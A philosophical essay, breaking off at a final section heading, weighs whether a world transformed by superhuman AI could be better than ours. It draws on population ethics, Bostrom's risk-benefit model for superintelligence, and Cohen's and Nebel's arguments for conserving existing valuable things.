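# Can a world that replaces ours be better? Radical change and the loss of what people value

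## What it means for a world to end and be replaced

A transformation is a change after which the main practices, roles and institutions of a society no longer exist. The shift from foraging to farming was one, the industrial revolution was probably another, and many people who work on artificial intelligence expect it to bring a third. Philosophers can ask whether the world after a transformation is better than the one before it and, if so, how much the loss of the old world matters. They draw on value theory, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what is good and how good it is, and on population ethics, which deals with comparing outcomes in which different people exist.

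In a short 2023 post, *The other side of the tidal wave*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, guessed that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. She felt more distressed than that risk alone would explain, because she also found it hard to imagine life going well if humanity survived. Superhuman AI seemed likely to end or badly disrupt much of what she likes about the world: writing, explaining things to people, friendships in which each person can be of use to the other, pride in skills, thinking, learning, working out how to get things done, making things, and easily telling what is conscious. She did not trust the replacements to be good, or to be good for us, and she doubted that anyone could undo the change.

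In one of the recurring replies, a reader suspected Grace of status quo bias, a preference for the present state merely because it is the present state. The reader suggested that her text would barely change if "industrial revolution" replaced "AI", yet most people would rather live now than in the Middle Ages. The best answer in the discussion accepted this history but disputed the conclusion. People who felt that way in the past were often right that much of what they liked would soon be gone, and right that this was sad, whether or not the change was good on net. The reader's comparison also leaves out the generations who lived through the industrial revolution, whose experience of it is a separate matter from whether their great-grandchildren were glad it happened. Others doubted the parallel itself, since earlier machines mostly replaced muscle and left the human brain at the centre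 of everything.

The other reply was that people adapt, and its best evidence is chess. One player said they would lose to a grandmaster 90 to 95 percent of the time, the grandmaster would lose to a world-championship contender by about 8.5 to 1.5 over ten games, and the world champion would lose almost every game to a program on a phone. This hadn't spoiled chess for the player, who enjoyed it more because the program could show afterwards what the best move had been.

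That is decent evidence about learning and pride in skills, but weaker evidence about other items on Grace's list. Chess players never needed their games to be useful to anyone, but friends can help each other only if each sometimes lacks something the other can give. And if later people do find things to enjoy, that wouldn't show those things are as good as what was lost, because people also adapt to losses.

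### Four things people mean by the end of a world

Extinction is the clearest case of a world ending, because no people are left. It can happen without anyone being killed. If everyone became sterile tomorrow and lived out comfortable lives, humanity would still be gone in a little over a century.

A way of life is the set of shared practices, roles and standards by which a group tells whether a life is going well. It can end even if everyone who lived it survives. For example, if the fish near a fishing village moved away for good, the families might take office jobs inland, eat better and live longer. But nobody could be a good skipper any more, and no child would be waiting to take over the boat. Most of what Grace feared losing would be lost in this way.

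If other beings replace humanity, the world remains occupied. The last human might die, for example, while robots go on running the cities and doing mathematics. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, thinks it conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog post from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, quotes him and describes how the centre of activity might move away from humans. In its scenario, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and begin to build copies of themselves. By 2075 there are ten trillion, alongside ten trillion digital minds that outdo human research effort by a factor of about a million. Humans still live on Earth at that point, so they have not yet been replaced. The post also raises a bleaker possibility, an orderly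 domain of joyless machines with no one alive to appreciate it. This would look like a replacement from a distance, but if nothing matters to the machines, humanity has gone extinct without being replaced.

A world can also change gradually until, after some generations, nothing recognisable is left. An English speaker today can follow Shakespeare with notes but cannot follow *Beowulf* at all, even though parents and children never stopped understanding one another. *Human life in a post AGI world*, a talk on the economist Tyler Cowen's website, applies this idea to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). The speaker expects that people will have to rebuild all human institutions, and compares the work to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about when a ship becomes a new one if its owners replace its planks one by one until none of the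 original wood remains. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* allows that life inside such a change might feel natural from day to day. This may only make the loss harder to notice, not smaller, and at no point would anyone think to object.

People rank these very differently, so it matters which one a person has in mind. One of Grace's readers thought that a "good" ending, in which AI gradually takes over every human skill, would be worse in many ways than a sudden death. Another would prefer a future resembling a grand theme park to the world as it is, and certainly to extinction. An argument about one kind of ending also may not apply to another. For example, evidence that people coped with the end of a way of life has no bearing on extinction, because nobody would be left to cope.

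### Better by whose standard, for whom, and than what

People who prefer the present to the Middle Ages judge by what people care about now. A devout villager from 1300 visiting a modern city might envy its dentistry but still think its inhabitants had lost the point of being alive. The same difficulty arises when we judge the future. Someone discussing Grace's post imagined a future whose inhabitants are happy because everything runs according to their values. Those inhabitants are ourselves or our descendants, after changes we would have refused had we understood them. That future is going very well by their standard but may be a disaster by ours, and the word "better" does not specify which standard to use.

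A second question is for whom the new world is better. In the fishing village, the skipper bears most of the loss and the grandchildren get most of the gain, but counting the grandchildren's gain raises a deeper problem. Many people hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition, that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. As the philosopher Derek Parfit put it, a "bad" act must be "bad for" someone. But who comes to exist depends on chance events, such as who meets whom and when, and a transformation disturbs nearly all of them. Someone born a century afterwards would almost certainly not have existed without it, so they cannot truthfully say it made their life better than it would otherwise have been, unless coming into existence is itself a benefit, which philosophers dispute.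 This makes it hard to count the gladness of people alive today about the industrial revolution as a gain.

Finally, whether a new world is better depends on what it is compared with. Suppose lives could be scored, and that they average 50 now, would average 60 after a fast transformation, and would have averaged 70 if the same technology had arrived slowly. The new world would then be better than the present but worse than the alternative. Grace's readers disagreed about the alternative more than they noticed. One was convinced that without well-designed superhuman AI humanity would almost surely die. Another wanted to end death and pain first and let people work out the rest at leisure. A strange and somewhat empty future would be better than extinction but worse than the unhurried future the second reader wanted. Philosophers who write about harm to future people usually take the alternative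 as their baseline, asking whether an act leaves people worse off "than things might have been", in the words of the Stanford entry on nonidentity.

### What has value, and in what way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example of a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. On the traditional view, the chain must end in something whose goodness doesn't derive from anything else. That thing has final value, which means it is good for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. Something that is good because it brings about another good has instrumental value. This distinction matters for Grace's list. A machine that produces better texts takes away nothing of value if writing is good only because it produces texts, but those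 texts don't replace writing if it is also good for its own sake.

There is also a middle case, in which something has value for its own sake on condition that it is useful. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that luxurious instruments, such as a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, are like this. A craft might well be too. People can prize it for its own sake and still find that prizing it feels empty once the craft is no longer useful to anyone. If so, a technology that took over only the useful part would also damage the value the craft has for its own sake, and the chess players' experience would be a poor guide to what happens to carpenters and teachers.

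The bearer of value is the particular thing, person or practice that is valuable, as distinct from the amount of value it has. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that a particular object can have final value because of its relations to other things. People may value an original painting for its own sake because a particular artist made it, a dress because Princess Diana owned it, and a wilderness because no human has touched it. One objection is that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with Diana. They reply that a wish for connection may explain how admirers came to value the dress, but does not show that they value it for its usefulness.

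Other philosophers would restate claims about the value of a particular thing as claims about the value of something else. W. D. Ross would have placed the value of the enamelled pan in a fact about it, perhaps the fact that something plays that role in a person's life. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, defends the older concept of intrinsic value against the idea that final value is distinct and more basic. The dispute matters when someone proposes a replacement. If the value lies in the fact that *something* plays the role, another pan will do just as well, but if it lies in this particular pan, another pan is a different good, however fine. *A Distinction in Value* attributes the wish to restate such claims to a mistaken belief that the only proper response to value is to prefer or promote it, when one might also protect or cherish it.

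We can't safely work out the value of a world by adding up the values of its parts. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal that sum, and C. D. Broad gave the example of two tunes that are each pleasing but make a cacophony when played together. If Moore was right, a society could replace each of its practices with a better one and end up worse. Some philosophers still defend adding up the parts, so Moore may be wrong, but they need to explain which parts to count.

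Grace doubted that the replacements would be good, and doubted separately that they would be good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) makes the same distinction, between what is good for someone and what is good *simpliciter*, or good without qualification. In the second sense, one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person, which is called impersonal betterness. The best-known theory of impersonal betterness is total utilitarianism, which the Stanford entry on nonidentity treats as the model. It ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, regardless of who exists.

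*Against person affecting views* (2009), a blog post, argues for impersonal comparison using a choice between mass sterilisation and a future of blissful descendants. The second is plainly better, and if someone brings about the first, there is reason to lament it. But that choice makes nobody worse off, and the descendants never exist, so the lament can't be for any person's sake. The post concludes that the loss falls on the world as a whole.

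The example is good evidence that people make impersonal comparisons, but weaker evidence that a world can suffer a loss. Philippa Foot thought that when people seem to call something simply good, they mean that it is good for someone they haven't mentioned. Richard Kraut and Korsgaard have each claimed that nothing can be good without being good for someone. On these views, the question of whether a new world is better has no answer unless we say whom it is better for.

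Even people who accept impersonal betterness may find some worlds impossible to rank by it. Neither Rodin nor Mozart was a better artist than the other, and it seems wrong to call them equal. Perhaps a world where people have perfect health and little need for one another can't be ranked against ours either. But things that differ in kind can sometimes be compared. Rodin was a better artist than Salieri, even though one was a sculptor and the other a composer. These examples concern artists, and whole outcomes may not compare in the same way.

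A *pro tanto* reason is a reason that counts without settling the matter. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a reason to go. If they come across a drowning child on the way, saving the child matters more, but the promise still counts, and they owe the friend an explanation. Value conservatism is the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it. That reason is usually taken to be *pro tanto*, so a value conservative can still support the replacement.

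### A better world, a duty to build it, and grounds for regret

Even if a new world would be better, it does not follow that we ought to bring it about. That conclusion also requires a theory of right action, such as classical consequentialism, which holds that everyone ought always to do whatever would make things best. Many philosophers reject this theory for reasons unrelated to technology. Some hold that a human life is "above price", meaning that it is not acceptable to kill one person to save one other, though it might be acceptable to kill one to save some larger number. On that view, a future could be somewhat better than the present, but not by enough to justify harming people to bring it about. Philip Pettit distinguishes values that people should promote from values they should respond to in another way. Loyalty may be of the second kind, since a loyal person does not betray one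 friend so that two strangers will stay loyal to theirs.

An act may also leave the world worse in an impersonal sense, by creating less wellbeing overall, without being worse for anyone. The Stanford entry on nonidentity explains that, on a person-affecting view, such an act may not be wrong.

A world can be better than ours and still leave people something to regret. The reader who preferred the theme-park future to the present, with all its sorrows, also shared Grace's apprehension, without contradiction. Regret would be out of place only if the new goods fully made up for the old ones, as a new banknote makes up for a torn one, whose value lay only in what it could buy. Other goods may not fully make up for a friendship in which two people need each other. If they don't, someone can knowingly choose the better world and still lose something by it.

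## The argument that greater value justifies the replacement

People who welcome a transformation can admit that it would cost us things we love and still think the cost worth paying. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The present world contains grave evils, including disease, early death, poverty and the suffering of animals.
2. A transformed world could be free of these evils, and could also contain goods that nobody has experienced yet.
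3. Losing familiar goods counts against the transformation only as an amount of value to subtract from the gain.
4. The gain can be larger than the loss.
5. So the transformed world is better, and there is reason to accept it.

The premises describe only what could happen, so they do not establish the conclusion. Justifying an actual transformation would also require showing that the gain is likely, and some philosophers doubt that it is, because a small error in the values that shape the future might eliminate most of it. G. A. Cohen, a value conservative, rejected the third premise. Even if the gain would come and losses are only subtractions, the argument still faces problems about who gains and whether anyone can subtract the losses from the gain.

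### What a transformation could remove and add

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year, and that suffering is widespread among humans and animals. He is unsympathetic to the idea that we should leave nature as it is. In a footnote from one of his books, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), an advanced civilisation reaches Earth and decides to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendour, including its predators and especially its psychopaths. Few of us would welcome that decision, and it isn't obvious why a gazelle should welcome our decision to preserve lions.

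For the second premise, Bostrom (2008) writes *Letter from Utopia* in the voice of a possible future person addressing a human of today. The future person urges people to secure life by defeating disease and ageing, expand their minds beyond the range of any human genius, and raise wellbeing until pleasure pervades everything they do.

He gives two grounds for thinking that life could be much better than it is. The first is that most people have had moments so good that they wondered why life couldn't always be like that, and then forgot about them within hours. The second is an analogy with music. A world without music would be terribly impoverished, but music depends more on our ability to hear it than on instruments, so there may be other goods that we miss because we lack the sense for them. The first ground seems stronger to me, because the best moments are real and show that human brains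 are already capable of experiences much better than ordinary life. The analogy makes it likely that some unknown goods exist, but doesn't show how good they are.

Some evils can be removed without replacing the world. Vaccination ended smallpox and left most people's way of life alone. An argument for replacing the present world must therefore appeal either to the unknown goods or to evils that ordinary remedies can't remove. Bostrom appeals to both. The writer of his letter says that the roots of suffering lie deep in the brain, so removing them means altering the brain, and warns that all emotions have a function and that "fools will build fools' paradises". He also says there is an "upside imperative" to make new enjoyments possible, beyond relieving pain. Someone who accepts only the duty to relieve pain has a reason to want cures, but a much weaker reason to want everything else to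 change.

Some familiar goods also depend on the problems that a transformation would solve. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort has no practical use and people can reshape human nature at will, and asks what would then give life meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges his answers by how strict a reader is about what counts as cheating. Readers who don't mind engineered bliss can choose it. Stricter readers can appreciate great art with enhanced taste, or drink tea, which is as enjoyable at 200 as at 100. People who want a chance of failure can climb Everest on foot, as climbers do today even though helicopters exist. For those who need to make a difference to someone, one person could pledge to be sad unless another reaches the summit. The last resort is ritual, or honouring a dead grandmother's wish that her descendants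 remember her.

The reviewer finds the pledge gimmicky, and it does look like a need invented to give someone a job. He also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year of perfect training, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who never missed a session. It is also unclear what people with no unmet needs would pray for. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) points out that even unlimited technology can't supply everything, because only one person can come first in a contest, however many want to.

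So the new world would keep some of the goods on Katja Grace's list, such as pride in a skill practised for its own sake, but friendships in which people need each other would be hard to keep. This doesn't refute the argument, because its defenders can acknowledge the loss of those friendships and say that the gain is larger.

### Who gets the gain

Suppose 100 people are alive now, 100 more will live later, and we can score each life. The change lowers the scores of the living and, as any transformation would, leads to different people living later.

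| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people alive now | 60 each, 6,000 in all | 50 each, 5,000 in all |
| 100 later people | 60 each, 6,000 in all | 90 each, 9,000 in all (different people) |
| Total | 12,000 | 14,000 |

The living lose 1,000 points in total, but later lives contain 3,000 more, so the changed world has 2,000 more points overall. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, the change is an improvement. Ranking by average wellbeing gives the same result, 70 against 60, because both worlds contain 200 people. Both rankings favor the change even though everyone who would exist either way loses 10 points.

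Suppose Anna is one of the later people in the unchanged world and Ben is one of those in the changed world. Ben can't claim that the change raised his life from 60 to 90, because without it he would never have existed. If people refuse the change, Anna can't complain that she could have had 90 instead of 60, because the life at 90 would have been someone else's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonidentity gives a cautious version of the person-affecting view, on which one future is worse than another only if it is worse for at least one person who exists in it. The changed world meets this condition because it is worse for the 100 living people. The unchanged world isn't worse for anyone who exists in it, since the living are better off there and Anna and her contemporaries would not otherwise exist. The unchanged world therefore isn't worse on this view, so it is hard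 to see how the changed one could be better, whatever the total value of each.

Courts have reasoned this way too. In "wrongful life" suits, a child with a serious genetic disorder claims damages because better medical advice would have led the parents to have a different, healthier child. Most courts have felt forced to deny the claim, since with better advice this child would never have existed.

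But a person-affecting defence of the present world gives no grounds for objecting to some changes that greatly reduce total value. Imagine a change that raises the wellbeing of 100 living people from 60 to 65, but replaces 100 later people who would have had lives at 60 with 100 different people who have lives at 20. The total falls from 12,000 to 8,500. If a life at 20 is still worth living, nobody is worse off than they would have been, so the person-affecting view provides no objection. Parfit's Depletion case has the same structure. A community uses up its resources, and people live slightly better for two centuries. Quality of life then drops steeply, but the people alive by then would not have existed under a policy of conservation. Parfit thought that so great a drop must give us some moral reason against depletion. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining that reason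 if what is bad must be bad for someone.

Anyone who dismisses Ben's 90 because it benefits nobody must therefore also dismiss the 20s because they harm nobody. This is awkward for people who fear a transformation because of what it might do to their distant descendants.

Some philosophers accept the awkward result. David Heyd denies that we can compare a life with never existing at all, and holds that choices about whom to create are neither permissible nor wrong. He adds that many reckless choices still harm people who would have existed anyway. For example, a parent who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child too. That helps with the near future, but a few generations after a transformation there may be nobody who would have existed without it. David Boonin suggests that our intuitions mislead us. A low quality of life often means that someone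 has made a person worse off, and we carry that association over to cases where nobody has. The entry replies that people who have studied Parfit keep the distinction clearly in mind and still think depletion is wrong. This reply only reports an intuition, but so does most of the support for the person-affecting view.

Its defenders have a stronger argument when they point to what the total view would permit. A world of 20,000 people whose lives each have a value of 1, barely worth living, has a total value of 20,000. The total view therefore ranks it above the changed world, whose total is 14,000, even if the 100 people alive now are among those whose lives fall to 1. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers deny that it is repugnant, or argue that almost every credible theory leads to some form of it.

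The alternatives have problems too. The average view rules out the 20,000, but it also rules out having a very happy child if everyone else is happier still. Critical-level theories count a life as a gain only above some threshold. If the threshold is 20, each life at 1 contributes minus 19, so the crowded world scores very badly. But ten people at 10 contribute minus 100 in total, while one person in misery at minus 10 contributes only minus 30. On this theory, it is better to create the miserable person than to create ten people whose lives are worth living.

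A defender of the transformation doesn't need any of these theories, because the gain in the example comes from better lives rather than more lives. Nils Holtug and others have proposed principles that require us to create a better-off person in place of a worse-off one, but only when the replacement is one for one. Ben takes Anna's place, so the later people's higher scores count, but the principles don't require us to favor 20,000 lives at 1. They also wouldn't support a transformation whose gain came mainly from there being more lives, such as one that produced trillions of digital minds.

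Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, instead counted existence as a benefit. On this view, Ben does gain from the change. Under Parfit's principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. He offered this principle as only one of several beliefs we should hold.

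The two kinds of reason can compete, as in Jeff McMahan's example of a third child who would be very happy but would burden two existing siblings. In deciding whether to have the child, the parents have to weigh the child's happiness against the burdens on the siblings. In the example with Anna and Ben, the change is justified if we give losses to the living less than three times the weight of gains from creating better-off people, and unjustified if we give them more. A mixed view like this fits most people's judgments better than either pure view, but the philosophers who hold mixed views have mostly not said what the weights are.

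### When the living gain too

The conflict goes away if the change also benefits people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a deliberately simple model to argue that it could. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average remaining life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

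Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after, the launch is worthwhile when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Even if the new world is so alien that people enjoy each year only half as much, the formula allows a risk of up to 94 percent, because the extra centuries outweigh the loss. If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent with quality unchanged, and no risk would be acceptable if quality halved. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and when he gives later years less weight, the optimal wait in his model gets longer.

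Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, is struck by Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today, since his earlier work stressed the vast numbers who might live in the far future. Bostrom says he is adopting a person-affecting perspective for his paper and leaving the impersonal one for later. The choice matters because, on a person-affecting view, the loss from extinction is only the remaining years of people now alive, while on the total view it also includes every life that would have followed.

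A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and even a world they can understand. A defender could reply that these wants belong in the quality weights, but then someone has to decide how many years of healthy life a world people can understand is worth.

### Whether all goods fit on one scale

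The scores in the example hide the same problem. A living person's score of 50 has to combine better health with, perhaps, a craft that nobody needs any more. The third premise requires that such a number exists, or at least that we can rank the combinations.

Pairs like Rodin and Mozart, where neither is better and the two are not equal, are "incommensurable" in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Someone who can't rank a transformed world against ours could apply the same test by imagining the transformed world with slightly fewer headaches. If they still can't say which is better, the two worlds were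 not equal to begin with.

One good explanation here is ignorance, because nobody can say what goods we have never experienced are worth. Another is that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Ruth Chang holds that very different things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Michelangelo with Mozart by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. She argues that such a small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. A series of transformed worlds, each slightly more painful than the last, would support the same conclusion about worlds. Critics dispute her argument, and even if it works, it doesn't help the case for replacement, because a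 world on a par with ours is not better.

Raz thinks that some goods depend on people's refusal to put them on a common scale. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, this is because refusing to make the comparison is part of being capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since a person who takes the money doesn't act against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. If Raz is right, that dependence matters a great deal, because a transformation could end the conventions and leave people who see nothing odd about the trade.

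A practical worry is that people who need a single number will measure whatever is easiest to count. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, recalls the eighteenth-century German foresters who replanted forests in neat rows to maximise timber. Yields rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But in clearing the undergrowth, the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil healthy, and after several generations the forests began to die. The example shows that a rising total may come from a bad scale, though it doesn't rule out a common scale altogether.

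### What survives if nothing can offset some losses

Incommensurability is weaker than the claim that nothing could make up for a loss. James Griffin uses "trumping" for the stronger case, in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. If being needed trumped health, the argument would fail at the fourth premise. But then one minute of being needed would outweigh the end of all cancer, which is very hard to believe. Griffin also describes a milder relation, in which *enough* of one good outranks any amount of another. Perhaps a life with enough real friendship outranks any quantity of pleasant afternoons. Either side could use this relation, since freedom from torture might outrank any quantity of craftsmanship.

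The feeling that nothing could replace what we lost is poor evidence for either relation, because we regret a loss when the gain is of a different kind, even if the gain is larger. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. If the choice were between two scoops of vanilla and one, the same person would take the two and wouldn't miss the one.

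If some losses are incommensurable with the gains, the argument works only if the gain is larger. An advantage of 2,000 points may not show that the new world is better when the lost goods can't be scored exactly, but the gain from ending disease and early death might be large enough to make it better anyway. If the gain is too small, whether a society can justify accepting the transformation depends on the standard it uses. Some philosophers think a justified option must be at least as good as every alternative, and by that standard neither accepting nor refusing the transformation would be justified. Amartya Sen's maximising standard requires only that an option not be worse than any alternative, so a society could justifiably accept or refuse the transformation.

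Even that permission carries a risk. Suppose a society trades its world for an incommensurable one, and later trades that for a slightly worse version of the first. Each step may be permissible, since neither leads to a world worse than the one it replaces, but the society ends up worse off than when it started. John Broome replies that a person who does this with careers is not irrational so long as they disown the earlier choice when they make the later one. A society could make its two choices a century apart, and the people making the second might not know the first world well enough to notice that they were choosing a worse version of it.

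## Reasons to keep what exists when something better could replace it

People who argue for replacement treat the loss of a familiar good as an amount to subtract from a gain. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, thought that they misunderstand what it is to value something. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends value conservatism, an attitude he thought every sane person shares to some extent. He did not aim to defend conservative parties.

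Cohen's attitude towards existing things combines three ideas. People respond to a thing's particular value when they value it as the very thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. A thing has personal value because of its special relation to someone. Cohen had a favourite pencil eraser, for example, though he didn't think it especially valuable. The third idea is that people should accept some things as given, since we can't and shouldn't shape everything to our own aims. Cohen found the wish to control everything repugnant, and illustrated it with a man who gradually replaces the flesh of his body with artificial parts.

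Most of the essay is about particular value. Cohen says that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one mistreats the first statue. That person treats it as if it were only a "vessel of aesthetic value", like a jug that is worth having only for the water in it. Another of his favourite examples was All Souls, a college with some old and rather insular traditions. He thought it could be right to refuse some reforms that would bring it into line with modern research universities.

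Set out as premises, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. If a thing has value for its own sake, it is worth cherishing.
2. Someone who cherishes a thing has reason to regret its destruction, whatever replaces it.
3. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world has no reason for regret when the replacement is at least as valuable.
4. So it is a mistake to care only about the amount of value, and some bias towards existing valuable things is right.

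The third premise is close to true by definition, and the second is very plausible. Someone can plan to use a phone until a better one comes out, but a man who promises to cherish his wife until he finds a better one misunderstands what "cherish" means. The first premise is less secure, because the world contains far more valuable things than anyone could cherish, and perhaps only the things people love merit cherishing. In that case the argument supports keeping only what people love, which is less than Cohen wanted.

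### Three accounts of the reason to keep things

People who share Cohen's reaction to the statue can disagree about what explains it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2022) distinguishes three explanations, each of which gives reason to keep a different range of things.

Cohen's own view, *existential conservatism*, holds that if an existing thing has value for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it, even when something equally or more valuable could replace it. The reason comes from respect for things that are more than means. Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he doubts that a reason to preserve them follows. Suppose you pick up a ten-dollar bill in the street, and one of your own blows away to the stranger who dropped it. Nobody has anything to regret, because money is only a means. Now suppose you lose one of Princess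 Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is equally valuable in the same way. If Cohen's view were right, you should have much more to regret than with the bills, and it isn't obvious that you do.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, makes a similar point with an example adapted from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A painter wants to paint particular new works and has no interest in the total value of art in the world. She might destroy one of her old paintings to make a new one, even knowing the new one will be worse. She doesn't treat paintings as vessels of value, but she has no bias towards existing ones either.

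A conservative could answer that the reason to preserve valuable things needs no further explanation. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) similarly proposes that the features that give certain things a particular sort of value, or that value itself, directly warrant conserving them. This may be right, but it offers little to someone who sees the same features but no reason to conserve anything.

*Attitudinal conservatism* is Scheffler's view that if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something equally or more valuable could replace it. This is because part of valuing a friendship, for example, is seeing yourself as having reasons to protect it, and if the friendship is worth valuing, you do have those reasons. Scheffler adds that valuing requires attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet.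 This explains why existing things have an advantage over possible replacements, including those people would value just as much once they had them.

*Object-affecting conservatism* is Nebel's own proposal. A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as a person is. A thing has a good of its own if events can be better or worse for it. If a thing with status-value would be better off for being kept, we have a reason to keep it, even if something equally worth caring about could take its place. On this view, bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem, and creating a new one elsewhere doesn't make up for that. Nebel contrasts this with G. E. Moore's view that value resembles mass, which isn't lost when one three-gram object replaces another. On Nebel's view, one person's good is a different quantity from another's.

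A critic could ask why we don't have an equally strong reason to create the replacement for *its* sake. Nebel answers that existing can't be better for something than never existing, a principle that many philosophers accept for people. But Parfit counted existence as a benefit. If he was right, and if the same is true of statues and colleges, someone could also create the new statue for its own sake, and that reason would compete with the reason to keep the old one.

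### Sandcastles, pleasures, a lost book and a changed college

Hardly anyone thinks we should keep sandcastles or chalk drawings for as long as possible, but existential conservatism seems to require this because they can be valuable for their own sake. Cohen exempted bonfires and shooting stars because it is in their nature to disappear. A defender could add that a permanent sandcastle would be less valuable, but then we would be letting it go out of concern for its value, which is the attitude Cohen criticised. Scheffler's view handles these cases more easily, because part of what people value in a sandcastle is that the tide will wash it away. On Nebel's view, it may be bad for a chalk drawing if someone scrubs it out before the artist meant it to fade, but it need not be good for the drawing to last for ever.

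Sensory pleasure is good for its own sake too, yet someone enjoying one sensation would be right to swap it for another that felt slightly better. Nebel explains this by saying that pleasure is good for the person who feels it and has no good of its own. An attitudinal conservative can say that people are attached, at most, to kinds of pleasure. If humans lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, the loss would be regrettable even if everyone felt better overall. The same would apply to the altered brains in Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*. People may have reason to preserve the ways in which humans can be content, even if they have little reason to preserve a particular moment of contentment.

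The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Suppose scholars find a fake second book by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and can recover Aristotle's own only by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks they would have reason to do it, and most people would probably agree. Existential conservatism supports keeping the fake because it exists, but gives no reason to recover Aristotle's book, which doesn't. Scheffler's view also has some trouble, because it relies on acquaintance and nobody alive has read the lost book. Quigley replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and can outlast its object. People still know a childhood home intimately after it is torn down, and they can learn a lot about things that vanished before they were born. But there is little of the lost book to be familiar with, so the wish to recover it may come more from curiosity than from any kind of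 conservatism.

In his last test, Nebel imagines that Cohen's own college, All Souls, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that someone then finds a way to reverse the changes. Cohen would surely want the old college back, but existential conservatism gives a reason to keep the new one, as long as it has some value for its own sake. Nebel thinks his own view gives the right answer, because the old college is more worth caring about. Quigley objects that this makes the case too easy, since anyone trying to maximise value would also restore the better college.

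In a fair test, the new All Souls would be slightly better than the old one. The new college would have its own claim to preservation, and the harm to the old one would already have happened, so Nebel's view seems to favour keeping the new one. Existing attachments would still be a reason to restore the old college while people remember it, but a weaker one each year. That seems about right, and it is an advantage of basing conservatism on attachment.

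Attachment can't account for reasons to keep things to which nobody is attached. Nebel says that he doesn't value opera or Slavic literature but would be wrong to let them perish if he could easily prevent it. Other people's attachments may explain that, but they can't explain why we should protect a wilderness that no one has ever seen. Quigley replies that such reasons, if they exist, are very different from the everyday attitude Cohen set out to explain, and that people who happily eat factory-farmed pigs can't be very sensitive to status-value. That is a fair point about psychology, but people often ignore reasons they have, so their behaviour doesn't show that the wilderness gives them none.

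### Whether the old thing is simply worth more

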